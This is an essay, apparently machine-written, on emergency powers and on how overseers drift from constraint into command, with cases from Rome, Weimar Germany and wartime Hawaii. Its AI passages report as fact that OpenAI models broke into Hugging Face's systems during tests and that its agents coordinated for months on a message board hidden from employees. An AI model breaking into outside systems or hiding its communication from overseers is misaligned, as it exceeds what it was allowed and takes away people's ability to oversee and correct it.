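# Emergency powers and how overseers come to take command under time pressure

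## Overseers, operators and emergency powers

Emergency powers legally allow a government or public body to act without its usual procedure or beyond its usual limits, but only in an emergency. Most countries have them. Lawyers and political theorists have long worried that a body that oversees others may start making their decisions for them when time is short. The same worry now arises over artificial intelligence, because AI models have broken into outside computers during tests and lawmakers are considering what a government should be able to order when that happens.

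For example, in September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, approved a loan of up to $85 billion to keep the insurer AIG out of bankruptcy. According to a federal court's opinion on the rescue, *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (Wheeler, 2015), the government took 79.9 percent of AIG's equity, chose a new chief executive and sent in teams to oversee the business.

The loan terms gave the government two different powers over AIG. The Federal Reserve (2008) announced that the government could veto AIG's dividends, though AIG's directors still had to propose them. The government could also choose the chief executive, who decides what the company does from day to day. The veto is an example of constraint, which is the power to inspect, forbid, stop or review what another body does without choosing what it does instead. Choosing the chief executive comes close to command,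 which is the power to decide what another body does and have it carried out. An overseer is a body whose ordinary job is constraint, such as a regulator, court or legislature. An operator is the company, plant or elected council that ordinarily makes the working decisions.

In *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, part of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished two powers. The "power of resolving" is the right to ordain something or to amend what others have ordained, and the "power of rejecting" is the right to annul what others have resolved. He wanted the monarch to have only the power of rejecting legislation. He thought the legislature would soon strip the monarch of all authority without it, and that liberty would be lost if the monarch could also resolve.

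### From reports to replacement

Several steps lie between the weakest constraint and outright command, and an invented incident can illustrate them. Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) finds one of its models working on a freight firm's computers, though nobody sent it there. This is plausible, since OpenAI confirmed in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal tests. A regulator with growing powers could do the following.

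1. Receive reports. The developer has to tell the regulator what happened and what it is doing about it. The regulator can do nothing with the report except read it and perhaps publish it.
2. Inspect. The regulator's staff read the model's logs, question the engineers and run their own tests. They may learn that the developer's report was wrong.
3. Forbid or stop. The regulator issues a stop order, and the developer must shut the model down. What the developer does with its staff and machines in the meantime is its own affair. An "AI Kill Switch" bill was in preparation in the US Congress in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Representative Ted Lieu's office.
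4. Allow resumption on conditions. The developer may restart the model once it has, say, cut the model's internet access.
5. Direct particular actions. The regulator issues a direction order: send six engineers to the freight firm, delete these files, keep one copy of the model running in isolation so that investigators can watch it.
6. Replace the managers. The regulator removes the developer's chief executive, or puts its own official above the chief executive, and from then on needs no orders at all.

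The lower steps correspond fairly well to what scholars of public administration call accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences can include a veto. Bovens stresses that accountability concerns past conduct. This is one reason it fits awkwardly with an emergency still in progress.

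A stop order is enough when stopping the model ends the danger. If the invented model runs only on the developer's machines, the regulator can halt it and deal with everything else without hurry. If the model has left copies of itself on the freight firm's computers, those copies keep running after the developer's machines are halted, and somebody has to find and delete them. A regulator that can only issue stop orders can do no more than urge the developer to do this work. The type of harm may therefore push a regulator towards directing the work itself, even if it has no ambition to take command.

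### When conditions become direction

Allowing resumption on conditions is the hardest step to classify. Montesquieu argued that when someone who can reject a measure approves it, they merely declare that they will not use that power. This is true of unconditional approval, but approval with conditions can be much more than such a declaration.

In the freight incident, the regulator could set lighter or heavier terms for restarting the model. Under the lighter terms, the developer may restart it once an outside tester confirms that it cannot reach the internet, and the developer can choose among a dozen ways to meet that condition. Under the heavier terms, the developer may restart it only on a listed group of machines, for three named customers, with a filter chosen by the regulator and an official approving each day's tasks. Formally, the regulator has still only declined to lift a stop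 order, but in practice it has dictated the one lawful way to run the model. If it also revises the terms every week in response to the developer's reports, it is managing the model through those revisions.

The sources differ on whether amending a decision is a form of constraint or of command. Bovens counts a forum's power to "block or amend" an actor's decisions among the possible consequences of being held to account, which makes amendment a constraint. Montesquieu grouped amending with ordaining. His classification seems more useful for studying emergencies, because an overseer with a strong enough stop order can get almost anything it wants through amendments.

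How close a condition comes to direction depends on how many ways of complying it leaves open and whether the operator can afford to refuse. A developer with other products can leave one model switched off and argue about the terms for months, but a developer that depends on that model for its income will sign. AIG's directors voted to accept the government's terms, but Wheeler gave that vote little weight because the alternative was bankruptcy and the company "was at the Government's mercy".

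### The three marks of collapse

"Collapse of constraint into command" means that an overseer has come to make the operator's decisions. There are three criteria for judging it.

Takeover of operating decisions is the central condition, and there is no collapse without it. The practical test is whose choice would have prevailed if the overseer and the developer had disagreed. An official who advises from the developer's control room is in command only if the engineers must follow the advice, whatever the official's job title.

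The next mark is loss of outside review of the overseer itself. Applied to the overseer, Bovens's definition means that somebody outside the regulator should be able to make it explain its orders, judge them and attach consequences. The International Law Association, in a committee report on some three decades of state practice, found that in emergencies decision-making tends to concentrate in the executive and court review may be delayed or restricted. Review can also fail while the courts stay open. In 2015 Wheeler held that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take AIG's equity. An appeals court then decided, in *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), that the shareholders lacked standing to bring the claim. It did not decide whether the equity term was permissible, as JURIST's *Appeals court upholds AIG bailout* (2017) records.

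The last sign that an overseer has taken command is that it fails to hand control back. Control has been handed back when the operator is making its own decisions again. An official announcement that the emergency has ended is weak evidence of this, because staff, contracts and conditions from the emergency can all remain after it ends.

Any of these marks can be present without the others, so each has to be checked separately. Suppose the regulator runs the developer's clean-up for nine days, a judge hears the developer's objection on the third day and upholds the order, and the developer's managers are back in charge on the tenth. This takeover is lawful, reviewed and brief, and it may well be the best available outcome. A regulator could also issue nothing stronger than a stop order but keep its evidence secret from every court, which would prevent outside review without any takeover.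 Or a court might faithfully review a takeover every six months and approve it every time for ten years. Treating all these cases as the same phenomenon would mean either condemning the nine-day takeover or excusing the ten-year one.

### The decision window

People who defend a takeover usually say that there was no time for anything else. That claim is open to a rough check. The decision window is the time from the start of an incident until the harm becomes irreversible (H), less the delay before anyone detects the incident (D), less the time it takes to carry out a decision once somebody has made it (E):

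W = H − D − E

In the freight firm example, suppose the model will have spread beyond recovery 240 hours after it first gets in, the developer notices it at hour 48, and shutting it down and removing the copies takes 12 hours. That leaves a window of 240 − 48 − 12 = 180 hours. If the law requires an independent panel to review any direction order, and the panel needs 72 hours, it finishes with 108 hours to spare. If the developer notices only at hour 170, the window shrinks to 240 − 170 − 12 = 58 hours, and the panel would report 14 hours too late. Only the detection time has changed, and with these figures the review no longer fits once detection takes longer than 156 hours.

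Real figures suggest that detection can be a bigger problem than stopping a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system for tracking and halting models on the company's research computers, and states that it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Yet Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that before the Hugging Face break-in, the company's AI agents had worked together for months, leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The 35-second figure also applies only to machines that OpenAI controls, and removing copies from someone else's computers would take far longer.

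When the window is shorter than the check, there are four ways to respond:

- Skip the check. The overseer acts and nobody reviews the order, then or later. This produces the loss of outside review directly.
- Do the check afterwards. Montesquieu favoured something like this. He thought the legislature should have no right to halt the executive, whose work consists mostly of "momentary operations", but should be able to examine how it had carried out the laws. The weakness is that a later ruling cannot undo irreversible harm, including harm that the emergency order itself caused.
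- Authorise action in advance. A legislature or court settles beforehand which event permits which order, and on the day an official only has to establish that the event has occurred. This works as well as the drafters' foresight.
- Act automatically. A machine carries out the response as soon as a set condition holds. OpenAI built Control Room to halt model output if Control Room itself goes down, for example. Review then has to move to the people who chose the condition, and somebody has to bear the cost of false alarms.

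None of the four helps if the window is zero or less, because even an instant decision would come too late. Only earlier detection or quicker execution would have made a difference. A temporary stop order, however, can sometimes lengthen the window by delaying irreversible harm while a panel does its work.

The arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows the inputs at the time. Someone has to forecast when harm will become irreversible, and the forecaster is often the overseer that would gain power if little time remained. Even an honest overseer may underestimate the time left, because it will probably expect more blame for acting late than for acting without review.

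### Declaring, using and ending an emergency

Under emergency powers, a government receives "extraordinary powers beyond its normal constitutional role", according to Khakee's *Securing Democracy*, a comparison of such powers in Europe. Many constitutions authorize these powers in advance. About 90 percent of constitutions have explicit emergency provisions, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, which describes them as rules on who can declare an emergency, when they can do so, and who then has which powers. According to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, these provisions may let a government limit some rights, delay elections and set aside some institutional checks to concentrate decisions in the central executive.

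An emergency power's trigger is the condition that must hold before anyone may use it. Some triggers require a formal declaration and some do not. The Federal Reserve lent to AIG under a statute that applies in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and its own Board of Governors approved the loan. The International Law Association likewise found that many governments took emergency measures without declaring an emergency.

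Where the law does require a declaration, declaring an emergency, using the powers and ending the emergency are separate acts. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976, as printed in the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2009), separates them. The President's declaration makes certain powers available, but nobody may use one until the President has named the statute that contains it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush named nine sections of law in the declaration itself. Orders under those sections are a further step, and disputes over their legality can go to court, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* points out.

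An emergency under the Act ends when Congress enacts a joint resolution to end it or when the President proclaims its end. It also lapses on each anniversary unless the President gives notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue. This last rule is a sunset clause, which ends a power or an order on a set date unless someone renews it. Montesquieu had the same idea, and would have let a legislature under threat authorise the executive to imprison suspects "for a short and limited time". How far a sunset clause limits a power depends largely on who may renew it. Under the Act the President can renew an emergency alone, and the 2001 emergency was still in force in 2009 after yearly renewals.

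When an emergency ends, the Act leaves in place any action already taken and any proceeding still pending. If a regulator had used such powers to install new managers at the freight firm's AI supplier, the end of the emergency would not by itself remove them, and a separate rule would have to set when they leave.

### Kinds of evidence

How regularly overseers end up in command is partly a theoretical question, because some writers deny that law can bind a government at all in a real emergency. Case histories of governments, banks and industrial plants show who gave which order and when, but historians tend to write up the dramatic cases, so these histories are weak evidence of frequency. Cross-national statistics are better evidence of frequency, though they mostly count emergency declarations and don't show who was in charge of what. Experiments and crisis exercises can vary the time pressure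 while holding other conditions constant, but their participants have nothing real to lose. AI incidents match the question most closely, but they are few and recent, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies involved. The record of time limits, legislative votes and court rulings helps show whether safeguards work once enacted, while the text of a bill shows only which powers its drafters want to create.

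## Theories of whether law can bind a government in an emergency

Writers on emergency government disagree about whether a state in serious danger can stay within its own law. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of several national traditions, calls the two camps legalists and extralegalists. Legalists want a constitution or statute to provide emergency powers and limit them. Extralegalists think a grave enough crisis requires the government to act outside the law. Most of these writers focus on presidents, cabinets and armies, and few discuss a regulator that takes over a company. Their theories are therefore more useful for understanding the loss of outside review and the failure to hand control back than for understanding the takeover itself.

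### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had an office for emergencies, the dictatorship, which later writers often discuss. Two consuls, elected each year, normally governed the city and commanded its armies. In a crisis, one of them could name a dictator, usually someone the Senate had recommended. The consuls stayed in office but had to obey him.

Each Roman dictator had a stated task, such as fighting a particular war, holding elections or driving a nail into a temple wall to ward off plague. Custom required him to resign as soon as he had finished it. Many accounts also describe a six-month limit, but recorded practice does not fit it well, and in Livy's history one dictator objects to such a limit as unorthodox. The Senate kept control of the treasury throughout.

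A dictator's fixed task limited what he could do to some extent. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius Capitolinus, whose task was to drive the nail, began raising troops for a war instead. He had to resign before he could march, and he faced prosecution the following year. But eleven years later Gaius Julius Iulus became dictator, supposedly to fight a war but really to get two patricians elected consul in breach of the law. The details of early cases are somewhat doubtful, because Romans began writing history only after the military dictatorship had passed out of living memory.

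Machiavelli defended the Roman dictatorship in his *Discourses on Livy*. He argued that republics decide slowly because several bodies have to agree, and that some dangers require a faster decision. A republic without a lawful fast procedure must then either perish or break its own rules, and breaking them for a good purpose makes it easier to break them later for a bad one. It should therefore create the procedure beforehand. Machiavelli thought the dictatorship was safe because the dictator had a short term and a single task, and could not abolish the Senate or remake the constitution. He blamed the loss of Roman liberty on long commands and on powers that citizens had seized for themselves.

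Rome stopped appointing dictators at the end of the third century BC, when its wars were far away and lasted for years. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC after winning a civil war. An assembly made him dictator to write laws and reconstitute the state, and gave him immunity for everything he had done or would do. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC to run elections, then for about a year, then under a ten-year grant, and, in early 44 BC, for life.

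If Machiavelli was right, we would expect emergency rulers to give power back when someone else appoints them to do one job quickly, and to keep it when they set their own task and term. Caesar fits this well. Sulla fits less well, because he had almost none of the dictatorship's old limits and still resigned within about three years. Both men also had armies behind them, so the change in the dictatorship may have been more a symptom of the Republic's collapse than a cause.

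### Schmitt and the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished two kinds of dictator in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator suspends parts of a constitution in order to save it. An existing authority appoints him, and his job ends once order returns. A sovereign dictator uses the crisis to make a new constitution and claims to act directly for the people. By this test, the early Roman dictators were commissarial, while Sulla, who had a mandate to reconstitute the state, comes close to being a sovereign one.

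A year later Schmitt made a more radical claim, which the American law professors Posner and Vermeule quote in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*: "sovereign is he who decides on the exception."

1. A rule can govern only the situations that its drafters were able to describe.
2. Nobody can describe every emergency beforehand. In a line that Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, quotes, "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated".
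3. So no rule can settle whether an extreme emergency exists or what would end it.
4. Somebody has to decide both questions anyway, and no rule binds that person's answer.

The first two premises are plausible, but they support a much weaker conclusion than Schmitt drew. A rule can specify who decides and for how long, and who may overrule the decision, without describing the danger. A Roman consul needed no definition of an emergency to name a dictator. A rule that every emergency order lapses after thirty days unless the legislature votes to keep it would work just as well in a disaster nobody had imagined.

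Schmitt could answer that a government facing destruction will ignore the thirty days too. That is a prediction about behaviour, and it is wrong if governments in grave danger keep to procedural limits they find inconvenient. His point about foresight supports the narrower prediction that lists of triggers will miss the next crisis and that officials will stretch old definitions to cover it.

### Rossiter's conditions and Agamben's doubt

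Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, accepted that democracies sometimes need a commissarial dictatorship and tried to work out how to keep it from becoming any other kind. His *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) compared Rome with modern Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and ended with eleven conditions. At the start, the dictatorship must be indispensable for preserving the constitutional order, someone other than the future dictator must decide to begin it, and there must be provision for ending it. While it lasts, it needs a legal basis, should change no more than the crisis demands and should make no permanent changes. People from every group that supports the constitution should take part, and those who use the powers must answer for how they use them. Someone other than the dictator must decide when it ends, it must not outlast the crisis, and the old arrangements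 should return as fully as possible.

Some of these conditions are stronger than others. "No more than the crisis demands" is the kind of standard Schmitt thought empty, because the person using the power usually judges what the crisis demands. A requirement that someone else decide when the emergency ends is much harder to evade, because anyone can check who signed. The US National Emergencies Act fails this condition because it leaves renewal to the president. Rossiter's view implies that emergencies under such a law would outlast their causes more often than emergencies that need another body's consent to continue.

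The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben doubted that the old arrangements return after an emergency. In *State of Exception* (2003), he argued that governments first suspended ordinary law for sieges and wars, then used the same devices against economic crises and terrorism, until rule by executive decree became a normal way to govern. He also rejected the question of whether such rule is lawful. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (2006), a review of the book, quotes his description of the state of exception as "neither internal nor external to the juridical order". On this view, a government uses law to suspend law, and the people affected can no longer tell which rules still protect them.

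Agamben gave more history than explanation of how emergency powers persist, and the law professor Oren Gross supplied part of that explanation. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) points out that emergency provisions can pass into ordinary statutes without a fresh debate, and that judges apply rulings from terrorism cases to ordinary crime because the same constitutional rules cover both. Agencies created for a crisis also tend to stay. All this is consistent with a weaker conclusion than Agamben's, since some measures may persist while most lapse. His thesis requires most emergency powers to outlive the danger, and his chosen examples cannot establish that, because he was unlikely to notice powers that quietly expired.

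### Politics as the real check

Posner and Vermeule adapted Schmitt to American government and dropped most of his philosophy. They studied the responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They argue that before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on a danger that no voter is pressing them about, and don't know what form it will take. Once the crisis begins, a body with hundreds of members and elaborate procedures cannot manage events from hour to hour. Courts become involved even later. Legislators usually exert power by refusing to act, but a frightened public will not tolerate that, so legislators hand power to the executive "and hope for the best".

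They use this to derive a sequence that can be checked against cases. In this sequence, officials first act under whatever old statute they can find. Franklin Roosevelt regulated banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and the Federal Reserve rescued AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed loans, though the deal was in effect a purchase.

Next the executive asks the legislature for new powers and gets most of them. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for about $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets without court review. The House rejected one version, and share prices plunged. Congress then passed a law that kept the core of the plan, released the money in stages and added overseers. The law also let the Treasury buy stakes in troubled firms, a power it had not requested. Posner and Vermeule note that this would let the Treasury take over banks and operate them.

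Courts become more willing to challenge the government again once the danger fades. The Supreme Court did not decide the merits of any case on presidential power over counterterrorism until 2004. It ruled against President George W. Bush's military commissions in 2006, and in 2008 it restored detainees' right to challenge their detention. Bush had lost much of his credibility by then, yet neither ruling ordered anyone's release.

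Posner and Vermeule don't think this is a failure that better law could cure. In an earlier book they argued that courts should defer to the executive when it balances security against liberty, and they maintain that a calm, rational legislator might delegate just as much as a frightened one. In their view, politics restrains a president. Bush defied statutes after 2001 but yielded to Congress in 2008, a change they attribute to his loss of popularity and to the more divisive question of who would pay for a financial rescue.

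One obvious objection to the claim that legislatures act too late is that they can act extremely fast. Gross records that Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 within an hour of receiving it, with only one copy of the bill available and no roll call in the House. In late 2001 the House of Commons took sixteen hours over a 118-page anti-terrorism bill. Posner and Vermeule can reply that the executive wrote these proposals, and that whoever writes the proposal largely determines the choice. This seems right, since a legislature that passes an unread bill within an hour is hardly in control of events. But the speed of these votes does weaken the common excuse that there was no time to ask for legal authority.

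A harder problem is that the theory is difficult to disprove. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that Congress cut the executive's requests substantially, and in 2001 attached a sunset clause to new surveillance powers. They treat these limits as marginal because the executive still ended up with far more power than before. Both descriptions are accurate, but if any gain in executive power counts as support for the theory, the evidence will nearly always support it. A fairer test is whether equally popular governments behave differently under strict and loose legal limits, and Posner and Vermeule should expect little difference.

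The 2008 financial crisis also counts against Schmitt's more dramatic ideas. *Crisis Lawyering*, a New Rambler review of a book by Wallach, reports that Wallach agreed that officials "cobbled together authorities where they could find them" but found no sign of a charismatic leader claiming to speak for the whole people. Even if politics is the real check on the executive, it is probably weakest in the first weeks of an emergency, when the executive is popular and most of the new powers are created.

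### Breaking the law openly

Gross began from assumptions that Posner and Vermeule largely share: emergencies call for extraordinary measures, constitutional arguments have never greatly restrained a government facing one, and emergency measures will probably spread into ordinary law. Unlike them, he concluded that it is better to keep legal prohibitions absolute and let officials break them openly, at their own risk. The public or its representatives would decide afterwards whether to punish the officials or ratify what they did. If the law were instead loosened to permit whatever a government is going to do anyway, the next government could use the loosened rule too.

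An early American case shows how this can work. A navy captain named Little seized a ship on presidential instructions that went further than the statute allowed. In 1804 the Supreme Court held him personally liable for damages, and in 1807 Congress repaid him. The repayment spared Little from ruin, but the seizure remained illegal, so later captains could not cite it as permission. Little could not have counted on being repaid, and General Andrew Jackson waited twenty-nine years for Congress to return a fine.

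Machiavelli would have objected that an illegal act done for good reasons teaches people to accept illegal acts. Gross considers a version of this objection from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a lawbreaking government "breeds contempt for law". Gross answers that constantly bending the law undermines it more than an occasional open breach does. That argument depends on breaches staying rare, and his own evidence gives reason to doubt that they will. When Americans sue federal officials personally for violating the constitution, the government now pays the damages almost automatically. Gross replies that officials still cannot be sure the government will pay, and that this doubt makes them hesitate, but the doubt shrinks each time it does.

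The model also depends on officials admitting that they broke the law. Abraham Lincoln came close in 1861, when he told Congress he had acted "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify his measures. Since then, as Gross concedes, presidents have invariably claimed that the constitution gave them the power they used. An official who can find a lawyer to defend an act has little reason to admit it was illegal. Posner and Vermeule would add that Congress has rarely enforced even its own limits from the 1970s, so punishment is unlikely. If Gross's proposal describes a workable practice, the record should contain open admissions of illegality and at least a few officials who were punished. Gross wrote about violent crises and set aside economic crises and natural disasters, so his proposal may not extend to them.

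### Review that is only a form

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus thinks both the deferential judge and the honest lawbreaker give up on law too early. In *The Constitution of Law*, he argues that a government claiming legal authority must be able to justify its actions by principles that protect people from arbitrary power. Judges, ministers and legislators all share this duty, with or without a bill of rights. An emergency may change which measures can be justified, but it does not remove the need to justify them. Where ordinary courts handle secret intelligence badly, he favours designing a body that can handle it. Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal with expertise in security as well as law, was one attempt.

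Dyzenhaus uses the term "legal black hole" for a situation in which the law offers a person no protection. A grey hole has the form of review, such as a tribunal with hearings and written decisions, but its procedures make it little more than a rubber stamp. He thinks judges should take no part in creating grey holes, because they let a government claim the legitimacy of law without submitting to it. Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects after 2001 shows that it can be hard to classify such systems. Detainees could contest the finding that they were dangerous, the tribunal had to review each case periodically, and the power lapsed unless renewed. Dyzenhaus still considered them to be in a black hole in one respect, because they faced detention without charge for the foreseeable future.

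Political scientists writing in Maravall and Przeworski's *Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2003) regard such duties as imaginary. They argue that the powerful obey the law when they are too weak to do otherwise or when obedience is convenient. Dyzenhaus answers that a government that abandons the rule of law also loses the ability to rule by law, since its orders become mere force. This has some appeal as a conceptual argument, but a government content to rely on force could ignore it. Vermeule makes the more practical reply that American administrative law already contains black and grey holes and that no one could realistically remove them.

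If Dyzenhaus is right, reviewers who see the evidence and can cancel an order should change outcomes while the danger lasts, whereas Posner and Vermeule would expect them to do so only after the danger has faded. Approval rates alone will not settle the dispute, because officials who expect real scrutiny may bring only their stronger cases. Researchers can learn more from what the tribunal was allowed to read and whether the government obeyed when it lost.

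### Emergency powers in ordinary statutes

Much of the debate over Roman dictators may concern an emergency arrangement that stable democracies now seldom use. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, contrast the Roman model, in which a constitution provides for a special regime, with a legislative model, in which the legislature passes an ordinary statute delegating special and usually temporary powers to the executive. Under the legislative model, the legislature stays in place to supervise and can amend or repeal the statute, and courts can check whether officials stayed within it.

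Both camps can claim this as support. A legalist sees an emergency governed by law from beginning to end. Agamben's followers see the exception becoming part of ordinary law, where nothing marks it as exceptional and no one has to declare it over. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes the powers expire unless they are renewed. The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule, under which each renewal would need a larger majority than the last.

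If Ferejohn and Pasquino are right, a count of formal declarations of emergency will miss much of the emergency government in the countries with the strongest legislatures and courts, so those countries may look more restrained than they are.

### The argument from speed

An argument that Alexander Hamilton used in *The Federalist* to defend a single president appears on nearly every side of this debate. In general form, the argument is that some harms arrive before a group can finish deliberating, and one person decides faster than a group. The group cannot decide in advance, because the right response depends on facts that nobody knows beforehand. Therefore one person must decide, without waiting for anyone's approval.

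Elaine Scarry, a Harvard social theorist, attacked this reasoning in an essay written a year after September 11. American presidents had for decades cited weapons that strike within minutes as a reason for bypassing Congress, and Scarry asked how fast the resulting system of centralised defence had been that day. In her timeline, American Airlines Flight 77 lost radio contact at 8:50 a.m. and hit the Pentagon 55 minutes later, at 9:45. Fighters in Virginia received their order to take off at 9:24, after 34 of those minutes had passed. They took off at 9:30, headed first towards New York, and reached Washington after the crash. The 9/11 Commission later put the crash at 9:37, which shortens the interval to 47 minutes, and found that the order rested on a false report about a different plane.

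No legislature or court delayed the defence of the Pentagon that morning. Detection (finding out what was happening) and execution (getting aircraft to the right place) used up the decision window, so having fewer deciders would have saved almost no time. This is Scarry's most useful result, and it applies well beyond air defence.

Scarry's other comparison is weaker. According to her *Who Defended the Country*, the passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 voted before they attacked the hijackers, and theirs was the only successful defence that day. She infers that defence should be distributed among citizens. But she compares only two flights, and the passengers of Flight 93 had learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes. They were also a small group in one cabin with a single question to settle, unlike a national legislature.

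Scarry later developed a more general reply in *Thinking in Emergency* (2011). "Thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible," she told an interviewer (The Rumpus, *Emergency Thinking*, 2011). Her model is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A bystander who restarts a stranger's heart acts within seconds, but the deliberation took place beforehand, when doctors argued over the procedure for years and the bystander practised it in a class. Scarry thus rejects the premise that a group cannot decide in advance, and explains how action can be quick without leaving everything to one person's judgement.

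The reply works best for emergencies that recur in much the same form, as cardiac arrest does. Schmitt's point about foresight still applies to those that don't. People can rehearse a good deal without knowing the danger, including who calls whom, who may halt what, and who reviews the order the next morning, but they cannot rehearse a choice between two courses of action that nobody had thought of. In *Democracy Won't Help*, Kahn also objected that deliberation will no more abolish a country's vulnerability than expensive weapons will. This is a fair objection to Scarry's broader hopes for citizen defence, but it is not a reason to prefer a single decider.

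Knight, another respondent to Scarry, doubted that the need for speed explained much of the growth in presidential power. He agreed that presidents cite the lack of time, but thought it an excuse for an expansion of executive power that had been under way since at least the beginning of the Cold War. If shortage of time does put overseers in command, takeovers should be common when there are only hours to decide and rare when there are months, and control should go back once there is time to deliberate again. A takeover that begins without time pressure, or continues long after the pressure has ended, needs some other explanation.

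## Case histories of emergency government

In three well-documented cases, a body with a limited role ended up governing for years: Germany's president from 1930, the US Army in Hawaii from 1941, and the state of Michigan in Flint from 2011. Only the army had to act within hours. Michigan reviewed Flint's finances for weeks before it stepped in, and the German president first acted to get around a vote parliament had just taken.

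### Germany, 1930 to 1933

Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, German voters elected both a parliament, the Reichstag, and a president, who was meant partly as a counterweight to the parties in the Reichstag. The president appointed the chancellor and could dissolve the Reichstag, while the Reichstag could bring down a chancellor. Under Article 48, the president could take the measures he thought necessary when public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He had to tell the Reichstag at once and revoke any measure it voted down. Schmitt argued in 1931 that this president was the constitution's true guardian.

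Friedrich Ebert, the Weimar Republic's first president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, against uprisings and later to deal with economic trouble. During the hyperinflation of late 1923, the Reichstag also temporarily transferred its powers to the cabinet through two Enabling Acts, which had both lapsed by the following spring. The historian Stibbe writes that the centrist parties preferred a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms to handing full powers to the military.

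In March 1930 a majority coalition broke up over how to pay for unemployment benefits, and President Paul von Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, appointed Heinrich Brüning chancellor without a majority. Weimarer Republik's chronology *July 1930* gives the votes that followed. On July 16 the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 to reject Brüning's bill to raise taxes and cover the deficit, and the government decided to enact a modified version by decree under Article 48. On July 18 the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag, and the government reissued the measures in another decree.

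In Weimar Germany, only the Reichstag could revoke the president's emergency decrees, and this check failed because the president could dissolve the Reichstag. An election could take place up to 60 days after a dissolution, and nobody could revoke a decree until the new Reichstag met. The constitution forbade dissolving the Reichstag twice for the same reason, but a government could easily find a new reason.

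The September 1930 election, in which the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, also made the Reichstag less willing to annul another decree. It still had the power to do so, but the Social Democrats, who had moved the annulment in July, now helped to defeat motions against Brüning's decrees. They disliked the decrees but feared that his fall would bring something worse.

Historians commonly give these counts for the three years:

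| Year | Statutes passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees | Reichstag sittings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

The counts give a minor order the same weight as a national budget, so they probably understate the change in 1930, when a few decrees already contained the government's main fiscal programme.

Franz von Papen, who replaced Brüning in June 1932, had even less support. On September 12 the Reichstag voted against his government by 512 to 42, on motions that included one to repeal a recent decree. Papen had already put a signed dissolution order on the speaker's desk, and the government treated the vote as void.

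Courts did little to limit the use of emergency powers. An article in the legal journal Justice lists the lack of a constitutional court with clear powers of judicial review among the constitution's defects. Germany did have a court for disputes between the national government and the states. It heard an important case after July 1932, when Hindenburg used Article 48 to put Papen in charge of Prussia, the largest state, and Papen removed its ministers. The court ruled in October that the ministers could still represent Prussia in the upper house of the national parliament, but that Papen could run the state temporarily, so they did not regain control of it.

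Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. After a fire in the Reichstag building, a February 28 decree under Article 48 suspended personal liberty and freedom of the press and assembly, and police used it to imprison political opponents. In March the Reichstag, with its Communist members in custody or in hiding, passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without it. The February decree stayed in force until 1945.

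Weimar Germany was a full collapse by the three marks. The president and his chancellors took over lawmaking, although Hindenburg mostly signed what the chancellors had drafted. Outside review existed until 1933 but had failed well before then, and nobody handed control back.

Only some of the decrees were issued under time pressure. When a large bank failed in July 1931, the government had to close the banks within a day or so, and a decree was a reasonable way to do it. The decree of July 1930 is harder to excuse, since the Reichstag had met in time and voted no. Brüning's defenders can answer that no majority existed for any budget, which was close to true after the September election. But that justifies rule by decree on the grounds of deadlock, not urgency, and a deadlock can last much longer than an emergency.

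### Hawaii, 1941 to 1944

Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor on the morning of December 7, 1941. That afternoon the governor of Hawaii, then a US territory, declared martial law and suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention. He also gave the army commander the powers of the governor and of the territory's judges. *Ex Parte White* (1944), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii, records that the transfer was to last "until the danger of invasion is removed".

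The Organic Act, the federal statute that served as Hawaii's constitution, required the president's approval. The governor radioed President Roosevelt that he had declared martial law and suspended habeas corpus. Roosevelt approved within about two days, so the outside check was fast enough. But the message he approved did not mention the judges' powers, the most drastic part of the proclamation, and officials in Washington did not receive the proclamation's text until 1943.

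The commanding general proclaimed himself military governor and closed the courts on December 8. He replaced them with provost courts and military commissions, which could try civilians without a jury or the usual rules of evidence. The army wrote the rules, tried people for breaking them and punished them. It froze wages and tied workers in essential industries to their jobs. It also imposed a curfew and a blackout, censored the mail and newspapers, and made residents carry identity cards with their fingerprints.

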